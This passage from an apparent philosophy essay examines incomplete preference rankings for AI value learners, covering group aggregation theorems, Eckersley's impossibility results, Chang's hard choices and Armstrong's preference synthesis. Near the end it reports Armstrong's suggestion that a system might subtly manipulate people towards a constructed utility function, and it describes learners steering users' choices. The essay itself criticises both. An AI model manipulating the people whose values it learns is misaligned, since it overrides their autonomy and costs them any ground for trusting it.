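Both questions apply when an assistant trades on a person's behalf. The assistant has to remember the offers it or the person has turned down, and it should compare whole plans when later offers depend on chance. In the coin example, it might accept both swaps and so act as if the person's weight on income were 0.48. That number describes the assistant's plan, so it shouldn't replace the range of weights in the assistant's model of the person.

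## Does a partial ranking help when the values of many people are combined?

Suppose five colleagues must all take the same job, chosen from the four in the earlier example. Each has an exact weight on income (0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.55) and can therefore rank all four jobs, but their rankings differ. The simplest way to combine the rankings is Pareto dominance, which counts one job as better for the group than another if everyone ranks it at least as high and someone ranks it higher. All five colleagues prefer A+ to A, but they disagree about the other five pairs, so those pairs stay unranked for the group.

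This rule has the same form as a multi-utility representation, with one utility function for each colleague. A single person whose weights ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 would have exactly the same ranking, but that person would leave A and B unranked because they had no view about which is better. Three of the five colleagues prefer B and the other two prefer A, so the gap in their ranking is a disagreement, which they may have to settle by voting, bargaining or compensating someone.

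A learner that pools everyone's functions into one set loses this distinction. It would report to the colleague with a weight of 0.55 that A and B are unranked, even though that colleague prefers A by 5.75 to 5.35. A better design keeps a separate set of functions for each person and works out the group's ranking only when a decision affects the whole group.

### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

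Some researchers want AI systems to use partial rankings because complete ones lead to paradoxes. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Eckersley argues from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of such outcomes can satisfy all the conditions in certain small sets, even though each condition is plausible. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have uncertain objectives, expressed as either a partial ranking or a probability distribution over complete rankings.

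One such theorem has four conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with better-off people is better.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make an outcome worse.
- Inequality Aversion: if enough people are badly off, raising them all to a slightly higher level is at least as good as keeping a smaller group very well off.
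- Quality: a population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.

The conflict appears in four populations, where a welfare of 100 is excellent and 3 is barely worth living.

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at 100 |
| 2 | The same million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 |
| 3 | 100 million people at 2 |
| 4 | 100 million people at 3 |

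Population 2 is at least as good as 1 by Dominance Addition. Population 3 is at least as good as 2 by Inequality Aversion, if 99 million badly-off people are enough. (They are just enough for someone who adds up welfare, and if they aren't enough for someone else, we can use a larger number.) Population 4 is better than 3 by Egalitarian Dominance. So 4 is better than 1, which violates Quality.

This argument doesn't assume that the ranking is complete. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, proves the result for any reflexive and transitive ranking, so allowing gaps doesn't make the four conditions compatible. But a gap lets a system leave two populations unranked when it would otherwise have to rank them in the wrong order. Eckersley shows that at least two of the four comparisons have to become gaps. If we drop only the comparison between populations 2 and 3, then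 2 is still at least as good as 1, 1 is at least as good as 4, and 4 is better than 3, so transitivity puts 2 above 3, which is the wrong order.

Eckersley proves a lower bound on the chance of error for probability distributions over complete rankings. Every complete ranking gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong, so the four probabilities of error add up to at least 1, and at least one comparison must have a 25% chance or more of being wrong. If a contradiction involves n comparisons, the bound is 1/n, so a contradiction built from a hundred comparisons may require only 1% doubt about each.

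The theorems don't show which comparisons to doubt. Parfit wanted to leave the levelling steps unranked, like the move from population 2 to 3. In his version, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 while the others rise from 95 to 99. He called the two outcomes imprecisely equal because the best things in life would be slightly worse. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, objects that the best things in life may improve for the people who gain, and that the step might change only how pain is distributed. He also argues that even if a small loss to one person and a similar gain to another were unranked, the gains should outweigh the loss once enough people receive them. These are good reasons to doubt that the levelling steps are real gaps in the ranking. A designer can avoid the contradiction by leaving them unranked, but that isn't evidence that the options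 are incommensurable.

### Arrow's theorem without completeness

Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The number of people is finite, each person's ranking is complete, and the rule has to meet three conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
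- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.

If the group's ranking must also be complete and transitive, the rule makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, keeps Arrow's other conditions but allows the group's ranking to be incomplete. The result is an oligarchy instead of a dictator. An oligarchy is a set of people who get their way whenever they all agree. Each member also has a veto, so if one prefers x to y, the group can't rank y at least as high as x. If two members have opposite preferences over a pair of options, the group leaves that pair unranked.

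The vetoes come from the smallest set of people whose agreement always decides the matter, which we can call G. Suppose that some members of G prefer x to y, but the group ranks y at least as high as x. We can add a third option, w, without affecting that comparison. Suppose everyone in G prefers x to w. Let the members who prefer x to y, and everyone outside G, prefer w to y, while the rest of G prefer y to w. The group must rank x above w because G agrees, so by transitivity it ranks y above w. But only the rest of G prefer y to w. Weymark shows that people who can prevail once against everyone else can always do so. The rest of G would therefore be a smaller deciding set than G, which is impossible.

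An oligarchy can have only one member, so dropping completeness allows a fairer rule but doesn't guarantee one. If the rule must treat everyone alike, the oligarchy must include everyone. With a slightly stronger condition about agreement, the only possible rule is the unanimity ranking we used for the five colleagues.

Treating disagreements as ties rather than gaps in the ranking doesn't remove the vetoes. Allan Gibbard had earlier kept completeness and required only strict preference to be transitive. This also produces an oligarchy, but its disagreements become ties. Weymark notes that if no individual is indifferent between any options, the same oligarchy leaves the same maximal options whether its disagreements are ties or gaps. Gaps therefore describe the group's disagreements more accurately but don't help it choose any more than ties do. Blair and Pollak (1982) weaken the requirement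 again, so that the group's strict preferences only have to avoid cycles. If there are more options than people, someone can still veto many of the pairwise decisions, and the share of pairs that person can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

Avoiding dictatorship also depends on allowing the group's ranking to have no single best option. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) reports a theorem by Pini and colleagues showing that a version of Arrow's result holds for partial rankings that must have a top or a bottom. A designer who allows incomplete rankings but requires the group's ranking to always have a single best option therefore still faces Arrow's problem.

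### More people, fewer rankings

Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible. We can see it by adding the five colleagues to the group one at a time.

| Colleague who joins | Pairs of jobs the group ranks, out of six |
|---|---|
| Weight 0.48 | 6 |
| Weight 0.52 | 5 |
| Weight 0.55 | 4 |
| Weight 0.45 | 2 |
| Weight 0.40 | 1 |

Under the unanimity rule, a new member can remove a strict ranking but can never reverse one. How many rankings are lost depends on who joins, and a sixth colleague with a weight of 0.50 would remove none. In a large population, however, almost any comparison will have a dissenter. If each person independently has a 99% chance of preferring x to y, the chance that all 300 people in a group prefer x is about 5%.

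Under the unanimity rule, a mistaken answer has the same effect as real dissent. If people make mistakes independently, at the 11% rate from Nielsen and Rigotti's easiest questions, 20 people who share a preference would all report it correctly only about 10% of the time. A learner that applies the rule to raw answers will therefore report disagreements that don't exist, so it needs to estimate each person's preferences before combining them.

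### Limiting how much each person counts

The group can recover some rankings by weighing one person's gains against another's losses. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumes that both individual and group preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions, with no negative weights.

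*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) doesn't require individual or group preferences to be complete. Under a technical condition, which holds when finitely many utility functions represent each person's preferences, a set of utility functions represents the group's preferences. Each group function is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, and the weights can differ between sums. Allowing every combination of weights gives the unanimity ranking, while allowing only one weighted sum gives a complete ranking, even if every individual's ranking has gaps.

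Between these extremes, the group can limit each person's share of the total weight. For the five colleagues, a weighted sum of their scores equals the score given by a weighted average of their weights on income.

| Share allowed for each colleague | Group's weight on income | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.40 to 0.55 | 1 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.458 to 0.502 | 3 |
| 15% to 25% | 0.469 to 0.491 | 5 |
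| Exactly 20% | 0.48 | 6 |

When shares are limited to between 15% and 25%, A+ and B are the only pair still unranked. The group now ranks B above A, although two colleagues prefer A. Every ranking that the limits add overrides somebody's preference, because the unanimity rule had already ranked every pair on which everyone agreed.

The limits also require comparisons between people, which can't be found in their preferences. Tripling one colleague's scores would triple their influence on the sum, so a 20% share means little until someone decides that a point on one colleague's scale matters as much as a point on another's. A learner can estimate each person's trade-offs from their choices, but choosing a common scale is an ethical judgement that the designer or the group has to make openly.

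In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) seeks a single rule that works for every possible group, including groups whose members have incomplete preferences, rather than a set of weights for one group. The rule must rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two. He proves that no such rule can give a complete ranking, satisfy independence and respect unanimous indifference, unless it treats all options as equally good. Suppose everyone is torn between x and y in a perfectly balanced way. A complete ranking must then rank the two equally. But under Danan's conditions, a comparison that holds for people with many utility functions still holds when some of those functions are removed. The rule would therefore have to rank x and y equally even for people who all prefer x.

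Danan proposes using two rankings in turn. The group first looks for agreement across a set of allowed weights. A narrower set leaves fewer gaps. If a pair is still unranked, the group judges each option by the weights least favourable to it. With no limits on shares, this fallback compares the lowest score any colleague gives each job, which is 5.35 for B, 5.25 for D, 5.2 for A+ and 5.0 for A. It keeps the agreed ranking of A+ over A and selects B. The fallback ranking violates independence and, like the maximin rule, depends on how one function's scores compare with another's.

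### When the individuals have gaps too

Unanimity becomes even harder to reach when individuals can't rank some of the options themselves. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) classifies the rules that satisfy Arrow-style conditions when individual rankings can also be partial. A member with a veto blocks a ranking by being undecided as well as by opposing it. Under the unanimity rule, if one person can't rank A and B, the group leaves them unranked even if a million others all prefer A.

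The weighted sums can have the opposite fault, giving the group a complete ranking when every member's ranking has gaps. Suppose all five colleagues are like the person in the original example and accept any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so that none of them ranks A against B. Under the theorem by Danan and colleagues, the group may keep just the function at 0.5 and drop the rest. That function ties A and B, so any small raise for A would make the group prefer A.

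Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a principle that prevents this. If no individual finds x at least as good as y, the group must not either. If everyone firmly agrees about at least one pair of outcomes, the principle holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one function from each person's set, some weighted sum of the chosen functions is in the group's set. Together with the usual condition about agreement, the principle implies that if all members have the same set of functions, the group must have that set too. The principle doesn't apply when one person prefers A and another prefers B, so the group can still settle disagreements by weighing people's interests. This makes it a good constraint for a value learner, which could then resolve disputes between people without ranking outcomes that none of them ranks.

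Gaps in individuals' rankings also create a conflict between judging people's prospects and judging final outcomes. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes a case that we can adapt to two colleagues with the same range of weights. A coin toss decides which jobs they get.

| Scheme | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | One gets A, the other B | They get the opposite jobs |
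| Second | Both get A+ | Both get B |

The first scheme gives each colleague an even chance of A or B, and the second gives each an even chance of A+ or B, so the second is better for both. But neither possible outcome of the second scheme is better than either outcome of the first, because in every comparison at least one colleague would have to rank B against A or A+.

Tarsney et al. use the case to argue against gaps. They find it plausible that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. If A and B are unranked, this principle conflicts with choosing what gives everyone better prospects. They think people who believe in gaps would most naturally reject the principle, and would then also have to reject the stronger principles that some philosophers apply to Hare's envelopes. An assistant that uses expected multi-utility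 theory already rejects the principle about outcomes, and it would choose the second scheme for the colleagues.

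## Should the gaps be filled by reflection?

A gap in someone's ranking may not last. A person who can't rank jobs A and B today might take B and, a year later, firmly prefer it. They may have discovered a preference they had all along. But some philosophers think that people partly make their values by choosing, and on that view the preference for B didn't exist until the person formed it. A value learner could wait for the person to form a preference, try to predict it, or fill the gap itself.

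### Committing, drifting and picking

In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts outside the will, from "will-based" reasons, which a person creates by committing to something. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can commit to a feature of one option and so gain a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while another person in the same position might commit to the financial security of law. *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (Chang, 2009) uses this idea to explain why one rational person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach.

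We can picture a commitment to free time as narrowing the person's range of weights on income from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.46. Job B then beats A, A+ and D at every remaining weight. The given reasons still limit which jobs a commitment can favor. The job at (7, 5) is at least as good as B at every weight in the original range, so no commitment within that range could make B better.

Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else to accept it, and the person can withdraw it a moment later. Rationality doesn't require a commitment either. Chang thinks people can also "drift" into an option because it is the easiest, or because it would please their parents. Drifting doesn't go against any given reason or create a new one. If a learner's only data is that someone took B, it can't distinguish commitment from drift. The difference matters if A+ becomes available a month later, because a person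 who committed to free time prefers B to A+, while one who drifted still can't rank them.

Raz gave the will a smaller role. Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* explains Raz's "classical conception", on which reason rules out the options that are worse than another and the person simply chooses among the rest. On this view, choosing B creates no reason for B. If Raz is right, the learner should not change the range of weights after the choice.

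Chang's argument for will-based reasons starts from what committing is. She thinks it is an act of willing something to be a reason, which we can't explain as a belief, desire, intention or plan. This act presupposes that it can succeed, as stipulating the meaning of a word does. It also seems implausible that an outside principle would supply the reason only to people who had already tried to create one. But an act can presuppose success and still fail, as casting a spell does. Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that the ability to create reasons by willing seems mysterious.

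She also notes that people often keep thinking about a career choice after becoming practically certain that neither option is better. This seems rational, perhaps because they are creating reasons. Elson replies that further thought can be worthwhile even when one option is clearly better. A prisoner who is sure of the best way to get past a guard, but has an hour to wait, can sensibly go over the plan again. Conversely, nobody should agonise over two bunches of bananas, even if they are unranked. The stakes and the chance of a mistake seem to explain these cases better than the creation of reasons does.

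Elson's own view still lets people fill gaps. If reasons depend on desires, and someone's desires don't settle how much a short commute matters against space to write, changing those desires changes the reasons. People can do this indirectly, through therapy or vivid reflection. So whether Chang or Elson is right, a person might come to rank A and B without learning anything new about either job. Elson also reports often picking an option without forming a desire for it, so a learner shouldn't assume a choice has closed the gap.

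### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong would have the learner fill the gaps. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and "under-defined", and considers the last problem the hardest. If an elected leader starts to act like an autocrat, for example, citizens could see this as tyranny to resist or as part of democratic politics to tolerate until the next election. Someone who has never considered such a case has no preference about it yet, and the one they form may depend on what they hear first.

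In Armstrong's research agenda, the learner starts by collecting "partial preferences", which are judgements within a person's mental model of a small part of the world, such as preferring to see a film with a friend rather than alone. The learner extends these judgements to situations the person hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and combines them into one utility function. It adds together preferences about the world, but combines preferences about the person's own identity in a way that avoids losing too much of any one of them. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, can change how much weight each preference gets. Where the person has no view about how to combine their preferences, the learner follows default rules, so it always reaches an answer.

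Armstrong wants an adequate result and doesn't claim that the defaults are uniquely correct. He thinks something would be wrong with the whole approach if a small change to the process led to disaster.

### Joining preferences that share no options

One version of the method looks for a utility function U whose differences match the strengths of the person's preferences as closely as possible. If someone prefers x to y with strength s, the penalty for a mismatch is

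s × (s − (U(x) − U(y)))².

The learner chooses U to make the total penalty as small as possible. Suppose the person prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, each with strength 1, where B+ is job B with slightly more free time. They have made no other comparisons. The total penalty is

(1 − (U(A+) − U(A)))² + (1 − (U(B+) − U(B)))²,

which is zero whenever each improved job scores exactly 1 more than the original. This fixes the difference within each pair but says nothing about how high one pair should be relative to the other. Armstrong's method adds a rule that every unconnected group of options must have the same average score.

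| Job | Score fixed by the answers | Score with equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | −0.5 |
| A+ | a + 1 | 0.5 |
| B | b | −0.5 |
| B+ | b + 1 | 0.5 |

The numbers a and b can be anything before the learner applies the rule. If a is 0 and b is 10, both versions of B rank above both versions of A, and the function fits the person's answers just as well.

The person therefore supplied two of the six comparisons, and the other four came from the convention about averages. That convention makes A equal to B and ranks A+ above B, which is the mistake that the small-improvement test detects.

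The convention can also let an irrelevant answer change the ranking. Suppose the person adds that A is better than a lower-paid version of A, again with strength 1. The three versions of A now score 1, 0 and −1, so A ranks above B, even though the person has said nothing new about B.

Asking the person to compare A with B would connect the two groups. Armstrong would do this with short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's state of mind as little as possible. But if the person can't rank the jobs, there is no preference to add, and the learner must still rely on the convention. Armstrong recognises that if the learner presses them for an answer, the question may create the preference it was supposed to measure.

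### Why does Armstrong want one function?

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wants to construct one mainly because he thinks it would be stable, while other kinds of preferences tend to drift. He also thinks people without a utility function lose value needlessly, and that the order in which they see their options can determine what they choose. For example, they might trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then refuse to go back to the mousse only because they have noticed the cycle.

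As people gain more control over their own minds, Armstrong expects these pressures to push them towards utility functions anyway. He gives the example of investment bankers who have largely trained themselves to maximise expected money. He would rather construct the function now than let chance events determine it. Someone who wants the order of events to matter could write that into the function explicitly.

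These are better arguments against cycles and uncontrolled drift than against gaps. A learner can store the range from 0.4 to 0.6 as stably as a single weight. The order of offers may determine whether the person ends up with A or B, but neither job is better, and an agent can avoid trades that leave it worse off by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Armstrong's prediction also doesn't specify which function a person will end up with. Someone who would eventually settle on 0.45 gains little from a learner that settles on 0.55 today.

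### Acting only where reflection agrees

In 2004 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more cautious use of reflection, called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI system would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would act only where these predicted wishes agree.

We can apply the same rule to one person. Suppose a learner predicts that the person's weight on income would settle at 0.43 if they first talked to people who regret missing their children's early years, and at 0.57 if they first talked to people who regret not saving. Both weights put A+ above A, but they put A and B in opposite orders, so the learner leaves that pair unranked. If the person merely lacked a fact about the jobs, different courses of reflection would probably lead to the same ranking once they included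 it. The rule therefore tends to fill gaps that come from missing information and to preserve those that a person could reasonably close in more than one way.

But agreement is not always enough. Suppose every predicted course of reflection ends with the person committing to free time. On Chang's view, that commitment creates a reason only once the person makes it, so a system that chose B for them today would be relying on a reason they don't yet have.

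Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related problem for an AI system that aims to satisfy the preferences someone would have if they were better informed. People's values also change through drift, acts of will and transformative experiences, and the later values need not be any more informed or rational than the earlier ones.

Armstrong has a different worry, that any process that stops once a set of values approves of itself could drift arbitrarily far from the person's starting point. He therefore wants to keep the result close to what the person originally cared about. Yudkowsky's rule gives some protection, because the system won't act if different courses of reflection drift in different directions and end up disagreeing, but it doesn't help if they all drift the same way.

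### Would norms for assistants avoid the problem?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment. They want AI systems to follow norms that suit the systems' roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. They point out that companies already do something like this when they ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, since these questions are about a standard rather than what the annotator would personally enjoy.

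The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. If a person were choosing between jobs A and B, such an assistant would help them make an informed choice without pretending to know which job is better or trying to optimise their life. It would also leave room for their values to change through exploration and reflection.

Wang replies that the norms for a role can themselves leave options unranked. Suppose the person is exhausted and asks the assistant to just name a job. Respect for their autonomy favours declining, and helpfulness favours answering. The norms may not determine which matters more. Wang adds that preference data will probably stay important because they are abundant, and because the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

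Wang is right that replacing preferences with norms doesn't guarantee a complete ranking. But norms can still guide how an assistant handles a gap in someone else's preferences. "Don't present A as better when the person can't rank the jobs" is a clear instruction, even if the assistant's own norms conflict in other cases.

### Should an AI system settle hard choices itself?

Even a system that recognised every hard choice would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, an agent has to form a preference where it had none, by deliberating and without learning anything new. Tossing a coin doesn't count, and neither does switching to a single reward function. If Sartre's student had resolved his choice, he would have changed who he was.

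An AI system that resolved hard choices this way would have to revise its own aims. Wang argues that no known technology lets a system do this the way people do. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but human designers set the higher-level rules for those changes, and the changes serve the designers' purposes. Programming a system to narrow its range of weights would be easy, but on Wang's account, the hard part is making the change come from the system's own deliberation about what to pursue.

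Wang sees several reasons not to build such a system. Its revised aims might conflict with ours, and the changes could make its decisions even harder to interpret. Resolving a hard choice requires only limited revisions, such as choosing a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, but designers may struggle to enforce that limit. And perhaps people should make some trade-offs between values themselves, however capable the system is.

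One argument for filling the gaps is that a system able to resolve hard choices could help when consulting a person takes too long and an arbitrary pick seems inappropriate. Such a system might also earn more trust. Wang suggests that if Sartre's student had formed a preference easily, we would think something was wrong with him, and that we may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. Wang also thinks that if AI systems can ever be accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve them instead of picking at random.

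Wang reaches no verdict, but for a value learner the case against filling the gaps by reflection is stronger. Trust seems to require only that a system recognise hard choices, and people can often deal with urgent ones by setting a rule in advance. The argument from accountability works only if AI systems can be responsible for what they do, which is doubtful. More importantly, an assistant that revised its own aims would not resolve the person's choice. If it came to care more about free time, the person would still be unable to rank A and B.

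### Who may fill a gap?

A person has the strongest claim to fill a gap in their own values. Elson thinks if it is unsettled whether a person has more reason to choose A or B, they may choose a therapist who will strengthen their desire for either one. This doesn't permit anyone else to choose the therapist. The person can also ask an assistant to pick a job for them. But on Chang's view, the assistant can't commit on their behalf, so handing over the decision may be a way of drifting.

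A learner that fills the gap early can change the person whose preferences it is learning. Suppose it settles on a weight of 0.55, so it lists better-paid jobs first and puts salaries in bold. If this moves the person's average weight from 0.5 to 0.55, then in the earlier model of shifting weights they choose A over B 84% of the time instead of half the time. The new choices seem to confirm the learner's estimate, although the learner caused them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly warn about AI systems that steer people into particular careers because the systems are programmed to treat those careers as best.

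Armstrong has worked on removing a learner's incentive to influence the preferences it learns. That would help, but a learner with no such incentive can still steer people by accident, through the order in which it presents the jobs. Armstrong also expects people to reject a machine's account of what they "really" prefer simply because a machine imposed it, so he suggests involving them in constructing the utility function. He raises the possibility that a system might subtly manipulate them towards that function once we are confident that the function is safe. But a safe function may not rank A and B as the person would have. People who discovered the manipulation would also have good reason to distrust everything else the system told them about their values.

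A designer who fills the gap affects every user. Left to themselves, some people who can't rank A and B would commit to income and others to free time, but a default weight of 0.55 would push them all towards A. They would lose some of the differences that Chang thinks people create through hard choices, and nobody could tell from the resulting data that those differences had been possible.

To avoid this, a learner needs to know how a preference came about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for models that can distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation or outside pressure. It notes that a bare preference ordering can't do this, because putting a career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. For jobs A and B, the learner can begin by asking why the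 person took B. It can narrow the range of weights if they decided that evenings at home matter more to them, but it should leave the range as it was if that employer happened to call first.
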